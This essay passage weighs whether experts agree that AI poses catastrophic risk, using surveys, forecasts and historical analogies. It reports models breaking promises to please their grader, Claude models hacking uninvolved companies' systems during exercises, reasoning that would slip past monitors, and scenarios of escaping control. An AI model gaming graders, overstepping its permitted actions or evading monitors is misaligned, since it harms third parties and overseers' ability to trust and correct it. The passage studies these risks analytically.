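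About 15% of the people invited took part. AI Impacts' *FAQ* compares this favorably with a larger survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, in which 4% took part. AI Impacts is defending its own survey, and a 15% response rate still leaves a lot of room for error. If the people who didn't take part would have given a mean of 5%, the mean for everyone invited would have been about 6.7%.

The newest detailed forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute surveys regularly. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes its experts as computer scientists, economists and technologists. They are a standing panel, not a random sample of a profession. Between May 19 and June 10, 2026, they considered a catastrophe, caused directly by AI, that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's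 *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's answers for two scenarios:

| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks | 1% | 5% | 10% |

An expert's overall estimate depends on how likely they think rapid progress is. If these were the only two scenarios, an expert who gave rapid progress a 25% chance would put the risk by 2100 at 4%, and one who gave it a 75% chance would put it at 8%. Two experts' estimates can therefore differ by a factor of two even if they disagree only about how fast AI will progress.

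The same experts' median forecast was a 62% chance of a smaller disaster by 2050, defined as an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. Superforecasters, who have excellent records in forecasting contests, put it at 70%.

Medians also don't show the extremes. An earlier study by the same institute, *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger. The worried participants, all experts in the field, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%. The skeptics, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%, about 170 times lower.

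Other recent results measure policy preferences or rankings of risks, though they can be mistaken for estimates of the danger. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favored slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems, but a researcher could want that because of unemployment or cybercrime. The newsletter The Attack Surface describes interviews in which 20 of 25 people ranked the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but this ranking only compares risks with each other and doesn't measure how large any of them is.

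The closest equivalent to an IPCC assessment is the International AI Safety Report. More than 100 experts contributed to *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) present as a synthesis of the scientific evidence. The UN, the OECD, the EU and 29 countries each nominated an adviser, but the experts had full control of the text, unlike the experts who write the IPCC's summaries. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the report's experts wrote that opinions vary widely on how likely humans are to lose control of AI. So the broadest group to have assessed the question does not claim a consensus on how likely that is.

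### "Catastrophe", "AGI" and "loss of control"

People in the field often ask each other for their "p(doom)", a best guess at the probability of a disastrous outcome. As Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) explains, some of them mean literal extinction and others include the collapse of civilization. Individual estimates also differ in their dates and conditions. The table includes a remark by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, from *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), and two estimates collected by the mathematician Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*

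| Who | Outcome | Date or condition | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | None | 5% (median) |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | More than 10% of people die within five years | By 2100, after rapid progress | 10% (median) |
| Dario Amodei | Something goes "really quite catastrophically wrong" for civilization, including through misuse | None | 10–25% |
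| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI | Extinction | None | About 50% |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | Extinction | Within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown | 70%, reportedly |

These figures can't be averaged or even ranked, because they cover different outcomes. If AI systems permanently took power without killing anyone, that would fit the AI Impacts definition but not LEAP's. LEAP's definition would include a war started by AI systems that killed 15% of humanity, even if the survivors rebuilt, while the AI Impacts definition probably would not.

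The difference can be large even for one person. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* lists Paul Christiano, who helped invent a standard method of training chatbots, with a 50% estimate for human extinction. In a 2023 blog post, he had given a 20% chance that most humans die within ten years of the arrival of powerful AI, and a 46% chance that humanity irreversibly spoils its future in that period.

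In 2023, AI Impacts tested the effect of wording by asking other researchers only about extinction or disempowerment caused by "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The median answer was 10%, twice the median for the general question. The two medians can't both be right, because a disaster from one cause can't be more probable than a disaster from any cause. Part of the explanation may be that people answer in round numbers, so a small shift in opinion can move a median from 5% to 10%. Naming a cause also makes such a disaster easier to imagine.

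The term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) has similar problems. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) points out that researchers dispute even what "intelligence" and "generality" mean. In the 2023 survey, respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. When asked about every occupation, they gave the same chance by 2116, although an occupation is mostly a set of tasks. LEAP avoids defining AGI by asking when more than half of its panelists will agree that it exists. The median answer was 2050, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. This makes the forecast easy to check, but panelists may be predicting when their colleagues will change their minds.

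The Forecasting Research Institute itself misreported the answers to a question of this kind. It had asked panelists to predict how the panel would later describe AI progress, but first reported their answers as if they were the probabilities of the different levels of progress. It corrected its report after a reader objected, according to the comments on *Introducing LEAP*.

*Loss of control* has several meanings. The International AI Safety Report uses it for systems that operate outside anyone's control. Others worry that people will gradually hand over so many decisions to AI that nobody can take them back, with no single moment at which control is lost. In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that AI development might accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". Its 1,171 signatories included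 the chief scientists of OpenAI and Thinking Machines. The statement calls this "a real risk", a phrase vague enough that someone who thinks the chance is 2% could sign it alongside someone who thinks it is 60%. The IPCC's word "discernible" was similarly vague in 1995.

A shared vocabulary wouldn't remove all the disagreement, because the groups also differ on what counts as evidence. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) includes an academic's account of an October 2026 meeting between AI safety researchers and university researchers. In this account, academics became wary of speculation after earlier generations overpromised and the field lost its reputation and funding. They are still somewhat more cautious, although less speculation is needed now that so many capabilities exist. Severin Field's 2025 survey of 111 AI experts found a related divide between those who saw AI as a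 controllable tool and those who saw it as an uncontrollable agent. The least worried experts were also the least familiar with basic concepts in AI safety. They may not have heard the arguments, or they may have found the subject unpromising and stopped reading.

The academic also mentions colleagues who expect AI to surpass humans at every mental task fairly soon but seem to live as before. Surveys record such private beliefs, not what researchers in a field take for granted in their work. If many people in a field give extinction a 10% chance and carry on with ordinary research, the field has not accepted the danger in Miller's sense.

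The calibration criterion seems to be met for the first claim, as long as "act against their developers' intentions" describes a model's behavior and not its inner motives. It is partly met for the second, because people use different standards of evidence and mean several different things by "control". It is not met for the third unless someone specifies the outcome, the date and the conditions.

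### Evidence from current models

Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a grader, usually automated, scores the model's outputs and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. A model trained this way might learn to do what its developers want, or it might learn to do whatever the grader rewards. Both kinds of model behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want, so ordinary tests can't distinguish them.

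Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what a model had learned about its grader. They trained two copies of the same model on invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the other, it was the reverse. Both copies then faced a coding task in which they could either keep an explicit promise or break it to finish. The researchers repeated this with an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3, taken from a training run without safety training:

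| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the documents said the grader rewards finishing | When they said it rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version was much more sensitive to what the grader supposedly rewarded. The team found the same upward trend on average across 14 coding tests, though its strength varied. The public version of o3 had safety training, so these percentages don't describe it. But they are good evidence that ordinary training for ability can push a model toward doing what its grader rewards over what its developers want.

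In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four real incidents in which its Claude models broke into outsiders' computer systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. In July the company had described three of these incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that their surroundings were simulated.

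The company changed its view after rerunning parts of the incidents with altered evidence. One model, Claude Mythos 5, continued its attack when the evidence that the target was real became clearer, and stopped only when that evidence was unambiguous. The company now blames recklessness in pursuing a task and biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue.

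Analysts quoted in Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* objected that such break-ins would not have happened without prompting. This objection is fair and limits what the incidents prove, since the testers had asked for an attack and the models attacked the wrong target. Anthropic found no sign that the models hid their actions, coordinated with each other or had goals beyond the exercise. But the developers plainly did not want their models to attack uninvolved companies, so the incidents support the first claim even if they don't show a model plotting against anyone.

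### The case for serious danger

Christiano now thinks there is a "meaningful risk" that people will very soon lose control of AI, with disastrous and permanent results (Chivers 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance that AI leads to human extinction at 10% or more, which he calls "ridiculously high" (The Jerusalem Post, *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*).

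The argument behind such warnings starts from the companies' belief that they could be close to automating AI research. Automated research could improve AI faster than people can learn to oversee it, and competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. Oversight would then depend on tests and automatic monitors, and recent evidence about both is worrying.

Anthropic's pre-release tests did not predict misbehavior this severe. One type of monitor, which reads a model's written reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to classify the targets as simulated. The company could not find a single root cause in its training. Højmark and colleagues add that a model may score well on safety tests because it tracks its graders. Punishing misbehavior may only teach it more about what graders check. On this view, a lack of visible trouble would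 be weak evidence that a much more capable system is safe.

The weak part of the argument is its last step, from misleading a monitor during an exercise to keeping control against people who are trying to stop the system. No experiment has tested that step at full scale. Work on known problems also seems to reduce them. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models did so about 30% of the time. In tests, Anthropic's new monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught such behavior. The company warns, though, that the newer models may behave differently outside a simulation.

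### The case for less alarm

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) make the best recent case against alarm in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly and call AI a transformative technology, but they think how fast people and organizations change will limit its effects more than the technology will. For instance, a new drug still has to go through clinical trials, however quickly an AI system designs it. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI to electricity and the internet and rejected treating it as a separate species.

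They also question the evidence that AI will soon improve itself without limit. Most tests of this use tasks whose results are easy to check, and the three researchers see a growing gap between AI's performance on such tasks and its performance on open-ended work. When they had advanced AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers. This result applies only to the models tested, and the researchers plan to repeat the test as models improve.

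Finally, they regard alignment, the effort to make models do what people intend, as only one of several defenses. They think the most neglected is resilience, a society's ability to absorb attacks and failures. If they are right, one misaligned model would not necessarily lead to disaster, because it would also have to get past the other defenses.

This argument is more convincing about AI's benefits than about its harms. A hospital has to adopt an AI system before the system can help anyone there, but Claude got into other companies' computers without anyone deciding to let it in. Resilience is a real answer to that problem, but the researchers themselves say society has neglected it, so it doesn't offer much protection yet.

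The two sides disagree less about current models than their conclusions suggest. Worried researchers emphasize how hard it is to verify what a model will do, while critics point to how much would still have to go wrong before a catastrophe. They could both be right, in which case the size of the danger depends on quantities that neither side has measured.

### Are the lines of evidence independent?

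The evidence for danger comes from theory, laboratory experiments, real incidents and forecasts. The criterion of apparent consilience requires these to be different lines of evidence, but some overlap more than they seem to.

The central theory, which predates today's models, is that money, information and continued operation are useful for almost any goal, so a system may seek them. The incidents partly fit this prediction. Mythos 5 tried to obtain money and accounts because it needed them for its task. But it sought them only for the exercise, and some models tried to abandon the task. Someone who expected a general drive for power would not have predicted this.

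The experiments are not fully independent of the theory, because researchers design them to look for the behavior it predicts. But a well-designed experiment can still produce a negative result. If the two copies of o3 had behaved alike, Højmark and colleagues would have had evidence against their hypothesis.

The incidents are not fully independent, because a single outside partner built all four of Anthropic's exercises and made the same kind of mistake in each. More independent evidence comes from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that reported unauthorized actions by Mythos 5 in its own tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the testers had given the model internet access on purpose, so a faulty configuration can't explain those actions. OpenAI's models were also involved in an incident at the company Hugging Face, so the problem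 isn't specific to one developer.

Forecasts add the least evidence because most forecasters already know about the theory, the experiments and the incidents, and base their estimates largely on them. Counting the forecasts as a further line of evidence would use the same information twice. Suppose someone starts with a 10% probability for a claim and sees evidence that is three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. The probability should rise to 25%. If experts then agree with the claim only because they saw the same evidence, the probability should stay at 25%. Treating their agreement as new evidence of equal strength would wrongly raise it to 50%.

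*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) is an extreme example. Researchers put the 2023 survey question to 241 language models from 33 developers, and nearly all the models named loss of control as the most likely cause. This is close to Goldman's case of the guru's followers, since the models learned from large, overlapping collections of human writing. The models' agreement shows which opinions are common in that writing.

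Apparent consilience seems to be met for the first claim. Experiments and incidents involving several developers support the claim, a government has contributed evidence, and Anthropic examined the main innocent explanation before rejecting it. The criterion is partly met for the second claim, because the support is extrapolated from weaker systems and the argument about society's other defenses is unsettled. It is not met for the third claim. The evidence may justify concern, but no accepted method turns it into a figure such as 5% or 50%, so the number comes mostly from judgment.

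### Who gains from worry, and who from calm?

Miller's thought experiment about smoking turned on who had paid for the research. Nearly everyone who studies AI risk has some interest in the answer, and many have interests on both sides:

| Group | What it could gain by stressing the danger | What it could gain by playing it down |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies | Attention, and rules that burden smaller rivals | Customers, investment and fewer rules |
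| Their researchers | Influence, and support for safety work | A rising value for their shares |
| Safety nonprofits | Donations and a larger role | Access to companies and their models |
| University researchers | Grants for safety research | A reputation for caution, and attention for other problems |
| Governments | A reason to control the technology | A lead over rival countries |

Critics often suspect that warnings of AI catastrophe are marketing, because they make the product sound powerful. Jacob Coxon anticipated this suspicion when he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces posts in which he wrote that people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that senior colleagues sound milder in the press than in private. His resignation is evidence of sincerity, because a marketing campaign would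 not require him to give up a job at a leading AI company, but sincere people can still share a mistaken belief.

Incident reports are also partly against a company's interest. Anthropic's assessment gave customers and regulators reasons for concern, though it may also make the company look candid. The independent evaluator METR has agreed to investigate the incidents with access to staff and confidential records, which should make selective reporting harder. Still, as with DuPont and CFCs, a company that thinks it is ahead may welcome rules that its rivals would find harder to follow. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'* reports that China described the American calls for a slowdown as a "Cold War tactic".

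The same suspicion applies to people who are less worried. Companies have billions of dollars at stake in rapid development, far more than the safety nonprofits have at stake. Kapoor and his coauthors published their essay to announce a new nonprofit, whose program assumes that institutions and bottlenecks matter as much as they say. That is no reason to think they are insincere, but a critic who discounts safety researchers because their organizations depend on belief in the danger should discount this essay a little too. Schneier's *AI Risks* (Schneier on Security, 2023) describes the wider pattern, in which business revenue motivates some factions in the debate and national security motivates others.

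Shared social networks are a further concern. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticizes the influence of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and has increasingly focused on AI as a threat to humanity. Critics of the movement think this focus distracts people from harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination. People in the same network read the same arguments and often know each other, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the same number of independent opinions.

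Self-selection can strongly affect estimates. Before a public discussion of AI risk at Harvard in 2026, the audience's mean estimate was 50.5%, about three times the researchers' mean in 2023. The organizers had changed the question slightly, and AI had advanced in the meantime, but much of the difference probably comes from who chose to attend. University researchers who distrust speculation also form a network, with their own teachers, journals and norms about which claims are respectable.

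No single interest explains the opinions on either side. The people who signed *Pacing the Frontier* work for competing companies, and the skeptics include both academics and professional forecasters. But the evidence about current models comes largely from a few companies and the small group of evaluators who work with them, mostly in the United States and Britain. The social diversity criterion therefore looks partly met for all three claims.

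### The three scores

| Claim | Consensus? | Calibration | Consilience | Diversity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current models sometimes act against their developers' intentions | Probably | Met | Met | Partly met | Borderline |
| Much more capable systems could escape human control | Unclear | Partly met | Partly met | Partly met | Borderline at best |
| Catastrophe has a given probability by a given date | No | Unmet | Unmet | Partly met | No consensus to assess |

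The first claim has the same grades as plate tectonics in 1970. The second resembles the 1995 claim that human influence on the climate was discernible, except that the IPCC had endorsed a common wording of that claim. There is no consensus on the third claim, so its grades only indicate what would keep a consensus from being knowledge-based if one formed.

The word "could" makes the second claim hard to score. Most experts would probably agree that escape is possible, but that is a very weak claim. They disagree about whether escape is likely without much better safeguards. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists assessing loss-of-control risk among its research priorities, which commits its contributors to studying the danger but not to any view of its size.

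A weaker version of the third claim might attract wider support. Even in LEAP's slow scenario, the median expert gave a 2% chance that AI will kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, so at least half the experts who answered put the risk at 2% or more. That still falls short of a consensus. The skeptics in the earlier study gave 0.12%, though for a more extreme outcome, which suggests that some well-informed forecasters would reject even a threshold of 1%.

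## Can the criteria work before the outcome is known?

Most of the historical claims were about the causes of something that already existed. Scientists who disagreed about the ozone hole could fly instruments into it, and doctors who disagreed about ulcers could try antibiotics on some of their patients. Nobody can examine a future AI catastrophe this way, so forecasters have to reason from theory, tests on weaker systems and the history of other technologies.

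Miller lists predictions of long-term trends, such as a gradual temperature change over a century, among the hard cases for deciding what scientists know. He contrasts them with predictions of precisely defined events such as a meteor shower. Meteor shower forecasts are easy to trust because astronomers have watched many showers and know how well their methods work, while forecasters of an unprecedented event have no such record.

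Experts may have excellent evidence that comes from conditions unlike the ones they are making predictions about. In 1986 radioactive fallout contaminated grazing land in Cumbria, England. Radiologists confidently predicted that the cesium in the plants and lambs would soon decline, and they were repeatedly wrong. Their model was based on alkaline clay soils, which bind cesium. In Cumbria's acid peat the cesium stayed mobile, so plants kept taking it up. An assessor could have found good support for the model without noticing that all of it came from other soils. Evidence from today's AI models has the same limitation, because more capable systems might be harder or easier to control.

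### How early did the evidence converge?

The comparison covers the four cases that involved a suspected danger, which excludes continental drift. The dates for consilience come from the earlier grades, except the date for ulcers, which is a new and rougher judgment.

| Suspected danger | Warning | Effect observed | Consilience met | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs destroy ozone | 1974 | 1985 | 1988 | 1978 (US spray cans), 1987 (Montreal Protocol) |
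| CO₂ warms the climate | By 1979 | 1995 | By 2007 | 1992 (UN climate convention), 1997 (Kyoto Protocol) |
| Bacteria cause ulcers | 1984 | Ulcers were already common | About 1994 | 1994 (US panel recommends antibiotics) |
| Bendectin causes birth defects | Late 1960s | No large effect found | Never | 1983 (company stops selling it) |

In both environmental cases, the evidence fully converged only after scientists could measure the effect. For ozone, scientists reported the hole eleven years after the warning and established its cause three years later. The grading partly guarantees this result, because a claim supported only by models could not get full marks for consilience. But a more lenient rule would also have accepted the mistaken forecast of slow and modest ozone losses, which came from the same models.

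Governments first acted on ozone and climate before the evidence converged. Doctors mostly waited for it to converge, and many patients had another decade of relapses. Bendectin left the market because of a suspected danger that later research mostly failed to find.

Waiting for convergence was survivable in all four cases. The ozone hole grew over years, and countries could still stop making CFCs after they understood it. If AI systems escaped human control, the event that settled the argument might be irreversible.

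### Forecasts that prevent their own confirmation

Chemists in the 1970s predicted how much ozone the world would lose if manufacturers kept making CFCs. Countries then restricted CFCs, so nobody will observe that loss. Miller, citing the philosopher Ian Hacking, notes that scientific knowledge can change the reality it describes.

This makes it hard to learn who was right. Suppose one forecaster puts the risk of an AI catastrophe without precautions at 20% and another puts it at 1%. Governments then take precautions that remove nine tenths of the risk, which lowers the two figures to 2% and 0.1%. Someone who found the two equally credible, and then saw no catastrophe, should give the first forecaster a credibility of

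0.98 / (0.98 + 0.999),

or about 49.5%. It was 50% before, so the happy outcome is almost no evidence against the more worried forecaster.

Expected precautions also affect today's estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that in the 2026 survey by LEAP, the expert panel on AI, some forecasters doubted that a catastrophe would kill a tenth of humanity because they expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules first. Their low estimates depend on governments acting, so a government can't reasonably cite them as a reason to do nothing. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU will restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

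Forecasters can reduce the problem by predicting what will happen with and without precautions, and by testing the steps that lead to the outcome. After countries cut CFCs, scientists could still check whether chlorine fell and ozone began to recover. AI researchers can study models without safety training under controlled conditions, as Højmark's team did with o3.

### A technology that won't hold still

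AI researchers study systems that companies replace within months, whereas doctors in 1994 were studying the same bacterium as in 1984. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% by September 2026. A team that spent those months carefully replicating a result could have ended up with a well-supported claim about obsolete models.

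Expert opinion about AI changed less than the technology did. In mid-2025, and again nine months later, LEAP panelists forecast how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040, on a scale of up to 10. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and that 74% of participants stayed within one point of their first answer. They may have been right to change so little, since nine months of progress needn't alter a forecast for 2040. But if experts revise their views this slowly, they may not reach agreement before AI has changed again.

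Claims about training methods should remain applicable for longer than claims about a particular model. If reinforcement learning pushes models toward pleasing their graders, that finding could still apply after every model in the original experiment is out of use, as long as developers keep using the method.

### Agreement made to order

People who know the criteria can also deliberately try to meet them. Miller warns, as Vickers himself does, against letting scientists aim for the 95% threshold for established facts. They might coerce or silence dissenters, and the agreement would then no longer be evidence for the claim.

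Miller's own criteria have the same weakness. An organization that wanted its position on AI to meet them could word the position so vaguely that everyone would sign, recruit signatories from many countries, and pay for several kinds of study that were unlikely to disagree. Miller describes an industry researcher who fed genetically modified corn to ladybugs. In one experiment, almost all were dead after eight days. In the next, the researcher stopped recording after seven days and concluded that the corn was generally safe. An outsider counting studies would have taken the second as evidence of safety.

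Dissent is probably easier to manufacture than agreement. If governments act only on a consensus, a company that opposes regulation needs only enough credible dissenters to prevent a consensus. Borgerson, whom Miller cites, suggests separating the certainty needed for action from the certainty needed for knowledge, so that manufactured doubt would have less effect. Miller replies that researchers in a field still have to know when they can stop answering their critics.

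Checking how an agreement formed gives some protection. The version of Vickers's rule on OUPblog requires a consensus "born of scientific labour", which would exclude a signature campaign. Preferring agreements that formed before anyone published criteria for them would also help. That is no longer possible for AI catastrophe, because Miller proposed his criteria in 2013, before today's AI models existed.

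### How well have forecasters predicted AI progress?

Without a consensus, an official might turn to whoever has forecast AI best so far. The largest test began in 2022, when a tournament collected predictions from 169 experts and superforecasters about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 questions, out of 172, that had known answers. Four of them concerned AI progress, and both groups had thought the actual results unlikely:

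| What AI achieved | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on competition math (MATH) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on exam questions in many subjects (MMLU) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on questions about long texts (QuALITY) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

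The forecasters underestimated some technologies but overestimated how much CO₂ machines would capture from the air in 2024. The median forecast was 320,000 tons among superforecasters and 600,000 among experts, while the actual figure was about 10,000.

Newer forecasts of AI progress were also too low. In 2025 the median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* expected AI to score 75% on FrontierMath by 2030, and AI passed that level about four years early. In spring 2026 the panel's experts predicted that by the end of the year AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. A model reached 3.1 hours on May 8, before the survey closed.

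The panel also predicted when AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of math problems with a million-dollar prize for each. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) gives the experts' median probabilities as 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. In September 2026 OpenAI published its AI's solution to one of the problems. A December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, which Todd cites, gave a median date of about 2054 for such a result.

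A prize rule could justify some of the low forecasts. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes, waits at least two years after publication before it recognizes a solution. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains that he gave only 2% for 2027 because of this rule. He gave 40% for 2030, about twice the panel's median. But experts who had noticed the rule would hardly have given 10% for 2027, so many of them were probably forecasting only whether a solution would be found.

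The panelists' written reasons show how hard it would have been to pick the right adviser. Optimists cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that his company was close to solving one of the problems, perhaps within a year and a half. A skeptic cited the president of the Clay Institute, who said in June 2025 that AI was very far from having anything serious to say about them. Hassabis was much closer to the truth, even though he had a product to promote and the solution came from OpenAI, not his company.

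Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated recent progress most, that AI experts did somewhat better, and that company leaders were slightly too optimistic. He estimates that developments the leaders expected within six months took six to eighteen. Todd had argued in March 2025 that human-level AI might arrive by 2030, and he chose which forecasts to score, so his ranking is less reliable than the tournament's. He also notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic growth by now.

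### Are accurate forecasters more worried, or less?

In the tournament, the correlations between short-term accuracy and beliefs about long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. There is therefore little reason to adopt the experts' higher estimates of the danger because of their better record on AI, or the superforecasters' lower estimates because of their general reputation.

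The test was also weak. Across all the resolved questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and individuals in both groups failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The formulas did well partly because many questions asked about unlikely events that didn't happen. A formula that always predicts no change will have an excellent record until the first catastrophe, so that record is no evidence about whether one is coming.

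The surprises about AI progress bear less directly on the danger. LEAP's median risk for 2100 was 2% after slow progress and 10% after rapid progress, so panelists who learn that progress is faster than they assumed should move toward 10%, unless they also change their minds about what fast progress would lead to.

AI systems may soon make such forecasts themselves. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI systems had probably caught up with skilled human forecasters on its standard test (de Neufville 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*). Alexander (2026) points out in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that researchers don't yet know how well this skill carries over to less ordinary questions, such as what would follow if something else happened. Most questions about catastrophe are of that kind.

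### What a missing consensus means

If experts haven't agreed that AI is likely to cause a catastrophe, an outsider can't use expert consensus as a reason to believe it. But the lack of consensus doesn't change the evidence from theory, experiments and incidents. In 1986, chlorine was causing the ozone hole even though there was no consensus that it was.

Officials can easily treat a claim that has not been established as one that has been disproved. Miller recalls that early in the Covid pandemic, the World Health Organization stated as fact that the virus was not airborne, then quietly withdrew the claim about two years later. He recommends that official bodies admit uncertainty when a question is unsettled. For AI, that means they should not announce that catastrophe is coming or that experts have ruled it out.

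Someone could object that this is too lenient toward alarming claims. People have warned about AI for many years, and if their arguments were good, more experts should have accepted them by now. Persistent disagreement would then be evidence against the danger.

The objection is correct in principle, but its force depends on how likely a real danger was to produce agreement by this date. Take someone who gives a serious danger a 10% probability. Suppose experts would have agreed on it by now with a probability of 20% if it were real, and 5% if it were not. After learning that they haven't agreed, this person should lower the 10% to

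(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.95),

or about 8.6%. If a real danger would have produced agreement 60% of the time, the answer is about 4.5%. The lower chance of agreement seems more realistic, because the systems in question don't exist yet and the evidence about their predecessors is recent.

A related argument is that people who disagree with equally informed critics should move toward the critics' view. Doing so would raise the skeptics' estimates as well as lower those of the worried. In the Forecasting Research Institute's earlier study of opposing groups, the worried participants estimated 20% and the skeptics 0.12%. The ordinary average of the two is about 10%, and the geometric mean, which forecasters often prefer for small probabilities, is about 1.5%. Even 1.5% is more than ten times the skeptics' estimate, so disagreement is a poor reason to dismiss the danger.

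### Weighing the cost of each error

People often make decisions without a consensus, and one way to do so is to compare the consequences of each possible error. The philosopher Heather Douglas argues that scientists should do this when they judge how much evidence is enough. Miller adds that an individual researcher and a whole community may reasonably weigh the errors differently, and the same seems true of a scientist and a government.

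Suppose a precaution costs C, a catastrophe would cost L, and the precaution would remove a share r of the risk. It is worth taking if the probability of catastrophe is higher than

C / (r × L).

If the catastrophe would cost 1,000 times as much as the precaution, and the precaution would halve the risk, it is worth taking when the risk is above 0.2%. LEAP's median estimates for 2100, 2% and 10% depending on how fast AI progresses, are both above that threshold, so someone who trusts the panel can act without first settling the speed of progress. The skeptics' estimate of 0.12% is below it, although they were estimating a more extreme outcome. For a precaution forty times as expensive, the threshold rises to 8%, which lies between the panel's two estimates, so the decision then depends on how fast AI will progress.

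The formula is much less helpful when L is enormous. Anyone who treats extinction as infinitely bad gets a threshold of zero, so every precaution passes, including contradictory ones such as slowing AI research and speeding it up to build better defenses. It makes more sense to compare precautions and ask for at least partial evidence that each would work. Precautions can also hurt people. Pregnant women lost an effective nausea drug when Bendectin left the market, and a long delay to AI research could postpone useful medicines.

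### Deferring on part of a claim

An official can also accept the parts of a claim that do well on the criteria and treat the rest as open. In 1984, this would have meant accepting that CFCs destroy ozone while doubting the forecast that losses would be small. For AI today, it means accepting that current models sometimes act against their developers' intentions. That is enough to justify secure test environments, monitoring and mandatory incident reports, even without an estimate of the probability of extinction.

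The claim that much more capable systems could escape human control has only partial support, which is a good reason to fund research and prepare emergency measures. There is nobody to defer to on the probability of catastrophe, so officials who use an estimate should present it as their own judgment or as the median of one panel.

This approach is cautious about what to believe, but it can lead to timid policy. The best-supported part of a claim is often the least alarming, because it describes what has already happened. Officials who acted only on that part would always be preparing for a repeat of the last incident. They still need to weigh the possible consequences of the parts that remain uncertain.

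### Naming the decisive observations in advance

The third approach is to write down today which observations would change the scores, before anyone knows which side they will favor. This limits hindsight, and it stops people from demanding new evidence whenever the old demand is met. The participants in the study of opposing groups tried something similar when they looked for questions with answers due by 2030 that would change their minds most. For Miller's criteria, a list might look like this:

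| Observation by the end of 2028 | Change in the scores |
|---|---|
| Rival developers and at least two governments find that capable models evade monitors built to stop them | Consilience rises to "met" for the claim that systems could escape control |
| Independent teams repeatedly try to get more capable models past their controls, and fail | Consilience falls for that claim unless its supporters can explain the failures |
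| The main surveys adopt the same outcome, date and conditions | Calibration rises to "partly met" for the probability of catastrophe |
| Researchers in many more countries, without ties to AI companies, repeat the main experiments | Diversity rises to "met" for whatever they confirm |

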